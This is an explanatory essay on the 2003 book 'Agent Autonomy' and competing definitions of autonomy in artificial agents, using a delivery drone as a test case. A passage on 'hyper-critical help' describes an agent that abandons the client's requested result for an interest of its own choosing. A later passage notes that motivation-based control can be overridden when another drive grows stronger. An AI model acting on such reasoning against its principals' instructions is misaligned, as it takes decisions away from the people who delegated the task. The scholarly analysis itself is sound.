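# "Agent Autonomy" (2003) and its competing definitions of autonomy in artificial agents

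## The book and the question it asked

*Agent Autonomy* (2003) collects eleven research chapters about artificial agents, the programs and robots that carry out tasks for people, and about what it means to call them autonomous. Henry Hexmoor, Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone edited the book. Kluwer Academic Publishers released the 288-page hardcover on 31 March 2003 as volume 7 of the series Multiagent Systems, Artificial Societies, and Simulated Organizations.

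The contributors did not share a definition of autonomy. In its summary of *Agent Autonomy*, the publisher wrote that people recognise autonomy when they meet it, but that "it is difficult to limit autonomy in a definition". According to the same summary, a satisfactory autonomous agent would have a long life, a high degree of independence, social skill, and goals in harmony with those of the people and agents around it. Independence and harmony are in tension, because an agent that keeps changing its goals to fit everyone else's is not obviously independent of them.

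### What researchers meant by an agent

Around 2000, researchers used "agent" for a program, robot or person that acts in an environment towards some goal. The environment could be a building, or a few databases and an email account. Roughly, an agent differed from ordinary software because nobody had to call on it each time. It kept track of its surroundings and acted when something there was relevant to its goal, whereas a sorting routine runs when another program gives it a list. In a multi-agent system, several agents act and affect one another, as when buying and selling programs trade in an electronic market.

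Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, in *Autonomy*, the book's second chapter, describe the agent that many people hoped for, a kind of second self that travels the electronic world for its user, closing deals and securing contracts. They find this picture "a little rosy" and think that whether it comes true depends on trust, since users will want some guarantee that the program won't lose their money. They compare the agent to a new employee, whose employer supervises the work at first and expects to be asked for help when problems come up. The employee gains autonomy in the task as trust grows.

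In that comparison, autonomy means roughly being left alone. Many researchers used the word this way, calling an agent autonomous if it worked without human intervention or oversight. This definition works well enough for one program and one user, but it becomes less useful as agents multiply. When dozens of agents form teams to solve particular problems, the user may be far removed from the workings of any one of them. It then means very little that no human is directing an agent, because another agent may be directing it instead.

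### A word in search of a definition

Researchers had been complaining about the vocabulary for years when the book came out. In *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, Luck and d'Inverno (1995) observed that as interest in multi-agent systems grew, researchers were increasingly using "agency" and "autonomy" to mean different things. Eight years later, Luck and colleagues still called autonomy "one of the most used but least operationalised words" in the field. They found this strange in computer science, where people normally have to define a concept precisely before they can program it.

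"Agent Autonomy" explains that hardly anyone had needed to define autonomy. People called an agent autonomous if it got round obstacles, made decisions that reflected its goals and dealt flexibly with others. Many took agents to be autonomous by default, which makes "autonomous agent" redundant. Used this way, the label describes only behaviour. It doesn't identify any process or part of the agent as the source of its autonomy, so an engineer who wants to build a more or less autonomous agent can't tell what to change.

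Those who did try to define autonomy exactly defined it in different ways. Huber, in *Considerations for Flexible Autonomy within BDI Intelligent Agent Architectures* (1999), defined it as a level of separation from outside influences, including other agents, to capture the intuition that autonomy is independence from such influences. BDI (belief, desire and intention) programs represent their goals explicitly, which Huber considered an advantage because people associate goals so closely with autonomy.

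By 2003, Luck and colleagues had identified two conceptions of autonomy in the literature. The first is the degree to which an agent can achieve its goals without help. The second, which they favour, is an agent's ability to generate its own goals, even if it needs help achieving them. A program could have either of these abilities without the other.

Castelfranchi (2001) began *Again on Agents' Autonomy*, his statement as chair of a panel on autonomy, with the sceptic's question: "Why wasting time with such a philosophical notion"? He granted that it was not obvious whether autonomy was a real scientific problem or a practical one, and pointed to a lively quarrel about it on a mailing list for agent researchers. But he judged his own theory, which tied autonomy to an agent's reliance on other agents for resources it lacks, to be close to the views of Hexmoor and of Suzanne Barber, another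 researcher on the subject. He took the agreement as a good start towards a shared set of concepts and a definition that engineers could use.

### The Seattle workshop

On 6 August 2001, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) hosted a workshop in Seattle called "Autonomy, Delegation, and Control: Interacting with Autonomous Agents". In this literature, delegation means relying on another agent to do something that serves one's own goal. A traveller who has a program book a flight delegates the booking, and the program delegates in turn if it gets its prices from another program. The workshop's three topics are connected because whoever delegates a task usually leaves some decisions about it to the other agent, and so gives up some control in exchange for not having to do the work.

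The workshop and the book share contributors and subject matter. Sviatoslav Brainov and Hexmoor had a paper at the workshop called "Quantifying Relative Autonomy in Multiagent Interaction", an earlier version of the book's fourth chapter, which has the same title. Myers and Morley (2001), who later wrote chapter 9, presented a framework in *Directing Agent Communities* that lets one human supervisor guide a group of agents, and a prototype that applied it to intelligence gathering. Other contributors approached delegation from computer security. Kagal, Finin and Peng (2001) used it as the basis for a model of trust in *A Delegation Based Model for Distributed Trust*.

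A second workshop followed in 2002 under the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), with the new subtitle "From Inter-Agent to Groups". Two of the book's editors, Hexmoor and Falcone, are listed in its front matter. AAAI's *Autonomy, Delegation, and Control* includes papers on the relation between trust and control, on an "absolute model" of autonomy and power, and on a large multi-agent system for assigning Navy personnel, a project that also appears in the book.

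### The eleven chapters

Roughly the first half of "Agent Autonomy", through chapter 6, is mostly argument about what autonomy is. The rest is mostly about how people and machines should share control.

The three editors open the book with "A Prospectus on Agent Autonomy". In chapter 2, Luck and colleagues argue that autonomy means generating one's own goals. In chapter 3, "Representing and Analyzing Adaptive Decision-Making Frameworks", Suzanne Barber, Cheryl Martin and their group treat autonomy as a share in making decisions. Brainov and Hexmoor try to quantify autonomy in chapter 4.

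Guido Boella's chapter 5 is about obligations and cooperation, which its title presents as two sides of social rationality. Obligations bear on autonomy because the notion is useful only when an agent can weigh a rule, or another agent's request, against its own goals and might refuse. If a machine could only comply with a rule, its designer would build the rule in and have no need to speak of obligation. In this setting, an agent is autonomous among other agents that have claims on it, which differs considerably from Huber's picture of autonomy as separation.

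In *From Automaticity to Autonomy* (pp. 103–136), Castelfranchi and Falcone (2003) ask what separates autonomous agents from automatic machines.

Chapter 7, by Michael Fleming and Robin Cohen, turns to a more practical concern: mixed-initiative systems, in which either the person or the machine may take the lead in a shared task. The term goes back to a teaching program from about 1970 that held a dialogue with its students, and researchers have never agreed on one definition. A present-day example would be a traveller and a program planning a trip together, with either free to make the next suggestion or ask the other a question. It is hard to decide when the program should ask, because constant questions annoy the user, but a program that never asks will eventually make a mistake, such as booking the wrong hotel. In *A User Modeling Approach to Determining System Initiative in Mixed-Initiative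 AI Systems*, Fleming and Cohen (2001) had already proposed using a model of the user to decide when the system should take the initiative. In the book they speak of "adjusting the autonomy" of such systems by reasoning about interaction. Autonomy here is a setting, in effect how much the program does by itself before it turns to the user, regardless of where its goals come from.

Chapter 8, "Interacting with IDA", by Stan Franklin and Lee McCauley, is about a working program, the Intelligent Distribution Agent. Franklin explains what it does in a separate paper, *An Autonomous Software Agent for Navy Personnel Work* (2003). The US Navy employed some 280 people, called detailers, to find each sailor a new post at the end of a tour of duty. IDA could do everything in a detailer's job except write the final orders.

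A case usually starts with an email from a sailor who wants a new assignment. If the sailor waits too long, IDA writes first. The program looks up the sailor's record, searches the Navy's list of open jobs, and drops those that fail a hard requirement. It then rates each remaining job on several considerations, such as moving costs or the policy that sea duty should follow shore duty, using a separate function for each, and adds up the ratings, weighted by importance. Starting with the best-scoring job, it builds a timetable of departure, leave, travel, perhaps training, and arrival, and counts the months by which the arrival misses the job's window. If the gap is too wide, it tries another departure date, and after several failures it may give up on that job.

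IDA's components choose which job to offer. One component proposes a job, and if no other component objects or proposes a rival within a certain time, IDA emails the offer to the sailor. The sailor can refuse it, ask for a particular base, or ask to wait for the next list of jobs, and the bargaining may take half a dozen messages. If they can't agree, IDA assigns the sailor a job anyway.

Franklin seems to mean two different things in calling this program autonomous. The formal definition, which Franklin had published with Art Graesser in 1997, is that an autonomous agent senses its environment and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda". But Franklin also writes that once the sailor's email has arrived, IDA acts "completely autonomously", meaning only that no human steps in. The agenda requirement in the formal definition is modest. An animal's agenda arises from evolved drives,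 and an artificial agent's from drives and goals its creator built in. Franklin counts many computer viruses as autonomous agents. IDA easily meets the definition, even though every drive it has came from its makers and serves the Navy.

The claim of complete autonomy also rests on tests in which human detailers played the part of sailors. IDA never dealt with sailors who were really seeking a post, because two years into the five-year project the Navy asked instead for a multi-agent system in which each of more than 300,000 sailors would have their own agent.

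The last three chapters are about keeping control of agents that can act alone. In chapter 9, Karen Myers and David Morley propose directing agents through policies. In chapter 10, Paul Scerri, David Pynadath and Milind Tambe write on adjustable autonomy, a design in which an agent's freedom can be raised or lowered while it works. Jeffrey Bradshaw and many colleagues end the book with an interim report on adjustable autonomy and human-agent teamwork in space applications.

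### A drone as a test case

IDA does too many things to be a good example for comparing definitions. A simpler example is a drone that steers itself and chooses its own route to a destination set by its operator, such as a clinic on the far side of a town.

The drone is an agent in the ordinary sense of this literature, since it acts in an environment towards a goal, and the operator has delegated the flight to it. Most people would readily call it autonomous, but applying the definitions in *Agent Autonomy* requires more information. Depending on the definition, that could be how the drone arrives at its route, where its goal of reaching the clinic came from, or how much of the decision-making the operator has kept.

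## Castelfranchi and Falcone on where automatic machines end and autonomous agents begin

Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, called autonomy a relational concept. On his account, whether the drone is autonomous depends on from whom and about what. Debt is relational in the same way, since people owe a certain sum to a certain lender and may owe nothing to anyone else.

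An agent can be autonomous from another agent or from the physical environment, and in almost any respect. In a commentary for *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy* (2012), edited by Duch, Tan and Franklin, Castelfranchi pointed out that an agent might be autonomous in perceiving and planning but not free to act, because it lacks permission.

In their 2003 chapter, Castelfranchi and Falcone treat autonomy as a relation among three things, in which x is autonomous about μ with respect to y. Suppose a drone chooses its own route to a destination that its operator sets. With respect to the operator, the drone is autonomous about the route but not about the destination. If the town's air traffic authority can close streets to drones in mid-flight, the drone is much less autonomous about its route with respect to the authority than with respect to the operator.

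This form resolves some disagreements about whether a machine is autonomous, since the two sides may have different values of μ and y in mind. But it doesn't restrict what x can be, so it also fits a balloon that has slipped its string. Where the balloon goes no longer depends on its owner, yet nobody would call it an autonomous agent.

### Autonomy from stimuli

The balloon goes where the wind takes it, so it has no autonomy from its physical environment. But every agent's behaviour has outside causes. The drone turns because its camera detects a crane, and an engineer could trace the turn back through the circuits to the light from the crane.

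Castelfranchi called this the "Descartes problem" and answered it in 1995 with the notion of cognitive reactivity. Roughly, an agent reacts to its surroundings, but how it reacts depends on its goals and its reading of the situation. The same crane may make the drone turn left on one flight and right on the next, and have no effect on a third, depending on where the drone is going.

In the lecture slides *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (2011), Castelfranchi used this idea to separate real agents from things that merely have effects, such as rain and cold, and from stimulus-response systems, which do something useful but contain no representation of what it is for. A real agent represents its goal and compares the world with it. If the goal is satisfied, the agent does nothing, and otherwise it acts. Its behaviour also depends on anticipated outcomes that don't exist yet, as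 when the drone compares routes it hasn't flown.

### Who can change an agent's goals

Castelfranchi treated social autonomy, or autonomy from other agents, separately and divided it into two forms. An agent has executive autonomy if it is free to choose how to pursue a goal that someone else has set. It has motivational autonomy, or goal autonomy, if it has goals of its own that don't derive from another agent's will. With respect to its operator, the drone has executive autonomy but no goal autonomy. In the 2011 slides, Castelfranchi called goal autonomy the complete and true form.

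The distinction is not entirely sharp, because a means can also be a goal. To reach the clinic, the drone may set itself the goal of crossing the river at the north bridge. Pianca and Santucci (2022), in *Interdependence as the key for an ethical artificial autonomy*, cite the 2003 chapter for the view that executive autonomy covers sub-goals like this one but not ultimate ends. Choosing the bridge therefore doesn't count as goal autonomy, because the drone goes there only to reach a destination the operator chose.

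Castelfranchi proposed a "double filter" to protect an agent with its own goals from the influence of others who want things from it. One filter is for beliefs and the other is for goals. Others can change the agent's goals only by changing its beliefs, and even then it adopts a new goal only if doing so serves a goal it already has.

Suppose a nurse wants a colleague to swap shifts. She can tell him that she needs the day off, or that she will work for him at Christmas. He first has to believe her, which depends on whether what she says is relevant and credible. Then he has to see that swapping serves something he wants, such as a free Christmas or her happiness. Offering him money might get him to swap, but it won't make him believe that she is ill. Castelfranchi's "Pascal law" is that promises and threats don't change beliefs. The name presumably refers to Pascal's wager, in which the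 prospect of heaven gives an unbeliever a reason to want to believe but no evidence.

Castelfranchi called the condition on goals "self-interested" adoption, but he denied that a self-motivated agent has to be selfish. In the 2011 slides, agents mostly adopt another's goal in exchange for something, as when Adam Smith's baker provides dinner for money, or to cooperate towards a common goal. Castelfranchi allowed that they occasionally do so altruistically, with no further aim.

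The drone fails these conditions. When the operator types in new coordinates, the drone adopts a new goal without first forming a belief, and it cannot refuse. An engineer could easily fix part of this by giving the drone one permanent goal, to be wherever the operator wants it, and making it treat incoming coordinates as evidence of what the operator wants. The operator could then change the drone's destination only by changing its beliefs, and the drone could even reject a message with a forged signature. Otherwise it would fly exactly as before. The new destination would still serve no interest of the drone's own, because the engineer installed the permanent goal too. The condition about beliefs is useful for security, but it makes an agent socially autonomous only if the agent already has goals of its own.

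It also gives power to whoever supplies the beliefs. In the 2012 commentary for Duch and colleagues, Castelfranchi counted "autonomy in believing" as a crucial dimension. An agent has this autonomy if it has independent sources of information and can resist false suggestions. If the drone gets its map from the operator and can't check it, the operator can keep it off the north bridge just by marking the bridge as closed, even though the drone still chooses its own route.

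### The criteria of 2003 and the thermostat

An automatic machine runs by itself, but only along lines fixed in advance. Not all researchers saw automaticity as the opposite of autonomy. According to Luck and colleagues, the AI researcher Luc Steels held that an autonomous system must be automatic and must also be able to form and adapt its behaviour while it operates. By that standard, most robots of the time were only automatic, because they were not independent of their designers' control.

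Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguished autonomous agents from automatic machines by how they work internally. Sartor and Omicini (2016) report these criteria from Castelfranchi and Falcone in *The autonomy of technological systems and responsibilities for their use*. An autonomous system tends towards certain results because of its internal constraints or representations. It perceives and interprets its environment, and it defines and selects the stimuli it considers. Its behaviour depends partly on its internal states.

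The drone does well on these criteria. It represents the clinic as its destination, interprets camera images as buildings and cranes, can ignore obstacles far from its route, and flies differently when its battery is low.

A household thermostat is harder to classify. If the room is at 18 degrees, it turns on the boiler when the dial is set to 20 but not when it is set to 16. Its behaviour depends on an internal state, and the room tends towards a certain temperature because of that state. Castelfranchi even listed such target values, which engineers call set-points, as internal goals. The thermostat also interprets its environment in a thin sense, since 18 degrees counts as "too cold" at one setting and "warm enough" at the other. The only condition it clearly fails is selecting stimuli. It responds only to temperature because the manufacturer gave it no other sensor, and it can't start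 taking account of an open window.

Yet most people would call a thermostat merely automatic. The three-place form doesn't explain why, because the thermostat fits it just as the drone does. With respect to the householder, the thermostat is autonomous about when to run the boiler but not about how warm the room should be.

One response is to treat the criteria as a scale, since interpretation can be more or less rich and a system can select among many stimuli or very few. Sartor and Omicini read the chapter this way, calling a system autonomous "to the extent that" it integrates stimuli into its cognitive structures, by its own standards and procedures, instead of merely reacting. On this reading, the thermostat is near the bottom of the scale and the drone is partway up.

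Pianca and Santucci come closer to drawing a line between automatic machines and autonomous agents, and they base it on learning. Citing the 2003 chapter, they say that an automatic system can't solve problems intelligently because it can't learn. They also take the phrase "beyond or out of automaticity" from the chapter (p. 113) and apply it to any artificial agent that performs reasoned actions based on adaptation and learning. Sartor and Omicini, however, associate learning with a different definition, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, and present Castelfranchi and Falcone's definition as an alternative to it.

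Learning seems to be the wrong place to draw the line between automatic and autonomous machines. A drone with a good map and a fixed search procedure can find a route to any address in town without learning anything, and it would be odd to class it with the thermostat just because it doesn't learn. Some thermostats also learn what time the household gets up. The scale fits these cases better, although it means giving up a definite boundary.

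Designers can also make a machine seem to meet criteria about inner workings by relabeling its parts. In another commentary for Duch and colleagues, Antonio Chella complained that designers put rules of thumb into their agents "disguised as 'cognitive' modules", and called this "wishful labeling of boxes". Chella was criticizing a different definition of autonomy, but the complaint applies here too. An engineer could call a thermostat's sensor reading a belief and its dial setting a desire without changing how the thermostat works. To place a machine on the scale, one has to know what its parts do.

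### Discretion

Falcone and Castelfranchi's distinction between closed and open delegation, in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999), offers a more practical way to tell the thermostat from the drone. In closed delegation, the client specifies the task completely and expects the agent just to execute it. In open delegation, the client specifies only a result or an outline of the action, so the agent must also find a plan and sometimes choose between plans. An agent has discretion about a task when the client leaves some decision about it to the agent.

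The thermostat's instructions have the form "if q, then do x", where q is a temperature below 20 degrees. Falcone and Castelfranchi did not count such an order as open, because the client has specified everything, even though the thermostat checks the condition. "Heat the room when it makes sense" would be an open order, because the agent would have to work out the condition itself.

Delegation is open when an operator gives the drone only the clinic's coordinates, and closed when the operator gives the same drone forty waypoints to fly through in order. An agent's discretion therefore depends on its arrangement with the client as well as on what it can do.

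Even this distinction is not sharp, since the drone with forty waypoints still corrects for the wind. Falcone and Castelfranchi conceded that testing a fully specified condition can be a complex job that needs its own plan, and that an autonomous agent always has to monitor and adapt its actions as it carries them out.

Clients delegate openly partly because they don't know enough to do otherwise. The drone's operator, for example, doesn't know which streets have cranes in them today. But a more intelligent agent is less passively obedient and more likely to do something the client didn't expect. An agent that gives what Falcone and Castelfranchi called critical help achieves the requested result but changes the plan. In hyper-critical help, it gives up the requested result to serve an interest the client hadn't considered. For example, a drone might take medicine to the hospital instead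 of the clinic because the patient had been moved. Such a conflict can arise even if the drone has no goals of its own. Falcone and Castelfranchi deliberately left such goals out of the 1999 paper and considered only conflicts that come from an agent's willingness to help.

### Dependence, norms and groups

Castelfranchi and Falcone's *Founding Autonomy* (2004) traces autonomy to an agent's powers and resources. Some are internal, such as its architecture, skills and knowledge. Others are external and depend on what the agent can access, who competes with it, who helps it and which norms apply. For a given goal and a resource needed to achieve it, the agent is either autonomous from its environment and other agents or dependent on them.

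If the operator owns the only charger in town, the drone depends on the operator for any trip longer than one battery charge allows, however well it plans. If someone else opens a public charging station, the drone becomes more autonomous with respect to the operator, without any change to its software. The 2003 criteria would not capture this gain, because they concern only what goes on inside the machine.

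Dependence also gives others a way to influence an agent. According to *Bounded autonomy* (2007), a blog summary of Rosaria Conte and Castelfranchi's 1995 book *Cognitive and Social Action*, one agent can get another to adopt a goal that isn't in the other's interest, and relations of dependence and influence limit an agent's autonomy. In terms of the double filter, someone who controls a resource that an agent needs can easily show the agent that doing them a favour would serve its own goals.

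*Founding Autonomy* also has a longer list of kinds of autonomy, including norm autonomy. Judging by Castelfranchi's 2011 slides, an agent has norm autonomy if it could violate a norm and needs a motive to comply, as with obligations in Boella's chapter. A drone whose software keeps it out of the airspace around an airport has no norm autonomy with respect to that rule. It would have some if it could weigh the rule against a medical emergency.

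The list also includes control autonomy, which presumably concerns who checks the work. In the 1999 paper, the client can check the work itself, pass the checking to a third party, leave it to the agent that does the task, or go without it. A drone that confirms its own deliveries has more autonomy in this respect than one whose deliveries the clinic must confirm.

Castelfranchi and Falcone argued in 2004 that acting within a group limits an agent's autonomy, but can also increase it by giving the agent powers and resources. If the drone joins a fleet, it may have to fly in assigned time slots, but it can use the fleet's chargers and traffic reports. It then has less autonomy from the fleet about when to fly, and more autonomy from its operator about how far to fly. The three-place form is most useful here, because a single overall rating would have to offset the gain against the loss.

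### Later uses of the theory

Sartor and Omicini made cognitive architecture one of three dimensions of autonomy. The others are independence, meaning how far a system can accomplish a task without outside direction, and cognitive skills, such as the ability to gain new knowledge. They hold that a system can have very different levels of autonomy on each. A thermostat runs for years with almost no attention, so it is highly independent, but it has hardly any skills and a minimal architecture. A medical program that diagnoses rare diseases, but only when a doctor enters the symptoms, would be skilled but not independent.

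Sartor and Omicini were interested in legal and moral responsibility for autonomous systems, particularly military ones, where it matters which kind of autonomy a system has. In his lecture slides *Frontiers of Autonomous Systems*, Omicini (2018) wrote that the question about a weapon is who decides to pull the trigger, rather than who pulls it. A weapon's independence doesn't answer that question by itself. A landmine operates for decades without supervision, but the only decision anyone made was to lay it.

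Pianca and Santucci also deny that independence is the basis of autonomy. Their example of an automatic machine is a driverless underground train, which carries out a predetermined sequence of actions. They argue that since an automatic machine can do all its work without human intervention, something else must make a machine autonomous.

Pianca and Santucci look for autonomy in the machine's relations with people. A robot that works in homes or hospitals has to learn what people there find acceptable. Its programmers can't list all the norms in advance, because many are unspoken or differ between cultures, and a robot that only applied such a list would be automatic. Pianca and Santucci therefore propose that programmers set a few basic rules, such as a ban on harming people, and let the robot learn the rest from those around it, who can supervise it less as it improves. They call this relationship,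 in which the robot depends on people to learn and people depend on the robot to adapt, interdependence, and think that a social robot can become autonomous only through it.

Part of their case, which rests on Castelfranchi and Falcone, is that if autonomy is a relational notion and the relation is social, then autonomy can only result from social interdependence. This doesn't follow, because a relational notion in Castelfranchi's sense is one that needs a second party to compare against. A hermit can be highly autonomous with respect to the neighbours by having nothing to do with them. The argument about groups in *Founding Autonomy* is better support, although for a weaker claim. A robot that depends on hospital staff for its training may later be able to do more without them.

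Pianca and Santucci also discuss research on intrinsic motivation, which complicates the distinction between executive and goal autonomy. Engineers give a robot a very general aim, such as curiosity, instead of a particular task. The robot explores, guided by what is new or unexpected or by how fast its skills are improving, and finds and selects its own tasks. Strictly speaking, it has only executive autonomy because the engineers chose the final goal, but that goal is so broad that nearly everything the robot does counts as a means to it. If the drone's only instruction were to learn about the town, it would pick its own destinations.

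## Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe on autonomy as making one's own goals

A drone whose only instruction is to learn about the town would be fully autonomous under Luck and colleagues' definition, even though its engineers chose that instruction. Curiosity is one of their examples of a motivation, a standing drive or preference from which an agent generates goals. Unlike a goal, such as being at the clinic, a motivation doesn't describe a state of affairs to bring about. Greed, for example, can give someone a reason to adopt the goal of robbing a bank.

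Luck and colleagues define autonomy as an agent's ability to generate its own goals, which is close to what Castelfranchi called goal autonomy. They appeal to the word's Greek roots, "self" and "law", and treat an agent's goals as the rules it lives by. On this "strong view", autonomy is absolute, so an agent either can generate its own goals or can't. Luck and d'Inverno had already contrasted this view with Castelfranchi's relational account in 1995. They took autonomy to be the same in every context and wrote that it "either exists or it does not".

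Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe call the rival conception of autonomy as independence, which comes in degrees, the "weak view". On the strong view, a patient who needs a surgeon is still autonomous, because the patient decides whether to have the operation. An autonomous agent can even generate the goal of putting itself under another's authority, as people do when they defer to an expert. But Luck and colleagues accept independence as a practical approximation, because engineers can measure and adjust it, as Barber and Martin, and Brainov and Hexmoor, tried to do.

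The claim that autonomy is absolute is weaker than it sounds, because Luck and colleagues add in a parenthesis that they are ignoring "possibilities of degrees of goal generation". A drone with a single motivation and two possible destinations, for example, has less of this ability than one with dozens of motivations and thousands of goals. A machine still either has some of the ability or has none, but most of the interesting differences could be among the machines that have some.

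### The SMART hierarchy

This definition of autonomy belongs to a framework called SMART, for Structured and Modular Agents and Relationship Types. Luck and d'Inverno published the first version in 1995, with three tiers, and later added a fourth at the bottom. They wrote it in Z, a set-theoretic notation for specifying software exactly. In *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption* (1998), they defined the tiers like this:

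- An entity is anything with at least one attribute, a perceivable feature such as being white or made of china.
- An object is an entity that can do at least one thing, such as hold liquid.
- An agent is an object that has at least one goal.
- An autonomous agent is an agent that also has at least one motivation.

Luck and d'Inverno use "agent" in a much wider sense than elsewhere in the field. An object is an agent if somebody is using it for a purpose, even if it has no goals of its own. A cup is an agent while it stores someone's coffee, and a rock is an agent while a camper hammers in tent pegs with it. Calling the cup an agent describes its relation to a user and doesn't imply that it wants anything. Knowing about that relation can be useful. For example, a waiter who sees that a customer is still using a half-full cup of tea will leave it on the table.

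In an example from the 2003 chapter, Steve is using a cup as a paperweight when Mark wants it for his tea. Mark can try to share the cup by drinking from it without moving it off the papers, ask Steve to release it, or take it and risk a quarrel. He never has to negotiate with the cup itself, but if he wanted Steve's help, he would have to persuade him, and Steve would agree only if helping served one of Steve's own motivations.

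The cup got its goal from Steve. If every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would never end. Luck and colleagues stop this regress with autonomous agents, whose goals come from their own motivations. These motivations are "non-derivative", meaning that they don't derive from any further goal. The argument shows that if anything has goals, something must be able to generate them, but not that any machine can, since the regress would also stop if only people had motivations.

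The delivery drone has capabilities and a goal but no motivations, so it is an agent but not an autonomous one. The cardboard box that holds the medicine is in the same tier. Luck and colleagues accept this kind of result because they see no use in separating knives from robots when the difference doesn't matter to the problem at hand. But this means that the drone's ability to find its own way, which most people would notice first, doesn't affect its place in the hierarchy.

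### How a motivation produces a goal

Luck and colleagues represent a motivation as a triple, ⟨m, v, b⟩, where m is the kind of motivation, v is a number for its strength, and b is True if the strength is fixed and False if it can vary. A motivation may lead to action when its strength exceeds a threshold, or the strongest motivation may determine what the agent does.

The agent then searches a repository of known goals. It estimates how much each would serve its motivations, given the goals it is already pursuing, and adopts the goal or set of goals with the greatest benefit. It can also drop an existing goal if that would help more.

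Suppose an engineer gives the drone two motivations, each with a threshold of 6 (all numbers here are invented). The first, ⟨achievement, 7, True⟩, is a drive to make deliveries that stays at 7. This is above the threshold, so the drone is already on its way to the clinic. The second, ⟨hunger, 2, False⟩, starts at 2 and rises by 1 with every kilometre flown. After five kilometres, hunger reaches 7 and the drone looks for a goal that would reduce it.

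| Goal in the repository | Benefit to hunger | Effect on achievement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge at a station near the route | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| Go back to the depot and recharge | 6 | −5 | 1 |
| Land on a roof to save power | 1 | −3 | −2 |

The drone adopts the goal of recharging near the route and keeps the goal of reaching the clinic. If the strongest motivation took control instead, the drone would leave the route to recharge only once hunger exceeded achievement, a kilometre later.

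With these two triples, the drone becomes autonomous by definition. But a drone with no motivations could do almost the same thing by following a rule to recharge whenever its battery fell below 30%. Motivations make more of a difference when there are several, because the drone can then weigh a late delivery against a flat battery. Yet the definition requires only one, so an engineer could make the rule-following drone count as autonomous just by relabeling its battery rule as a motivation.

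"Generate" also overstates what the drone does, since it only retrieves a goal that someone has stored. d'Inverno and Luck (2012), in *Creativity through Autonomy and Interaction*, suggest in a footnote that an agent might discover new goals by analogy, but leave this to future work. *Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) objects more broadly that research on agents' goals assumes that goals or motivations already exist. It starts instead with a program that follows rules and has neither, and proposes algorithms with which such a program can come to see itself as if it had goals. The program becomes goal-directed only if it then adopts those goals.

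### Goals that come from designers

Luck and colleagues give the example of an autonomous robot that rivets panels onto an aeroplane and has motivations such as hunger and achievement. In the 1995 version, the robot fits tyres to cars. Hunger means keeping its power up, and achievement means fitting tyres. Luck and d'Inverno call this robot autonomous because it generates its goals in response to its environment and nobody imposes them. That is plausible for the goal of recharging, but much less so for the goal of fitting the next tyre, because the car maker wanted tyres on cars and built that aim into the robot.

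Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argues that AI systems in general can set goals for themselves only as sub-goals of what their designers want. A program that monitors people's mental health may learn for itself which messages are warning signs, but the aim of getting users to seek help came from its designers. Animals, by contrast, have their own goals, such as survival and reproduction. Popa thinks that even artificial creatures that could reproduce would do so for the sake of a research project, perhaps because breeding them was cheaper than building each generation from scratch. Popa's main concern is responsibility, which on this account lies with the people who design and approve a machine.

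Luck and colleagues could reply that nobody chooses their basic drives. Evolution gave people hunger, and if an outside origin disqualified a motivation, no human would be autonomous either. A critic could answer that designers have purposes and evolution doesn't, so the robot's hunger serves the factory while an animal's hunger serves no one else. But the fact that a drive began in someone else's purposes doesn't seem to settle whose it is. Sheepdogs have an urge to herd because generations of shepherds bred them for it, and it would be odd to deny that the urge is the dog's own.

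*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) proposes that an agent is autonomous if nobody retains authority over what it does, even if its builder wrote all its goals. If the owner can still revoke or override those goals, the agent is only a delegate. The power to switch it off doesn't by itself count as authority. Two riveting robots with identical motivations could therefore differ in autonomy because one factory had given up the right to override its robot's goals and the other hadn't. This test gives a clearer answer than tracing where a drive came from, but it makes autonomy depend on an agent's relations with others, which the strong view was meant to avoid.

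Philosophers who write about responsibility tend to require more than motivations. Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, draws on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory, in which responsible agents act through a decision-making process that responds to reasons and is their own. They make it their own partly by understanding how it produces their actions and accepting responsibility for those actions. Someone who inherited a greedy temperament could still meet this condition, but the riveting robot doesn't, because it has no attitude toward its hunger.

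Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, quote Luck and d'Inverno's definition and object that it leaves out rationality. They compare this to a child saying that 2 + 2 is 5 and defending the answer as an autonomous choice. They argue that an action is autonomous only if the agent has coherent reasons for it, and that unethical actions rest on incoherent reasons. For instance, someone who lies whenever it is convenient relies on others not doing the same, because otherwise nobody would believe the lie. On this account, a truly autonomous machine would have to be ethical, and the greedy bank robber is not acting autonomously. This might be the right standard for moral philosophy, but it is awkward for engineers. A bank's security staff need to know whether a machine can form its own plans, even if its reasons are bad.

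Nowostawski and Purvis (2007), in *The Concept of Autonomy in Distributed Computation and Multi-agent Systems*, question whether a program can be absolutely autonomous. They treat an agent as a computation that turns input data into output data. A second agent that can write all of those inputs controls the first. The first is relatively autonomous if no single agent can write them all, and absolutely autonomous if no group of agents can do so jointly. An operator who supplied all of the drone's data would control it, but would lose that control if the drone began using its own camera.

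In a closed system, where all data ultimately come from the agents, no agent can be absolutely autonomous. Nowostawski and Purvis conclude that absolute autonomy makes no sense in computation except as an assumption. The assumption is useful because a designer who treats other agents as beyond control will build an agent that can cope with refusals. In KEA, their multi-agent system, an agent must ask another for help separately for each task and try something else if the other declines.

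Their argument doesn't directly refute the strong view, because they use "absolute" differently from Luck and colleagues, who mean that autonomy has no degrees. A robot could have hunger even if one operator faked all its sensor readings. But the operator could make it hungry at any time by reporting a flat battery, so it is hard to see what its autonomy would be worth.

### Control through motivations, and a forecast

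If autonomy means generating one's own goals, then by definition nobody can control an autonomous agent from outside. Luck and colleagues answer that designers can still control the agent "on-board", by choosing its motivations. An engineer could keep the drone away from an airport by giving it a fear of airports. The drone would then have to recognise airports for itself, and Luck and colleagues accept that on-board control requires more and better processing of information about the environment.

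The fear also controls the drone less strictly than a ban would. If the drone acts on its strongest motivation and the fear has a fixed strength of 9, it may still cross the runway once its hunger reaches 10. Luck and colleagues warned more generally that strong autonomy could be "very dangerous" in tanks or missiles. They said that any safety-critical use demands extreme caution and extensive testing, and that other forms of control may be better.

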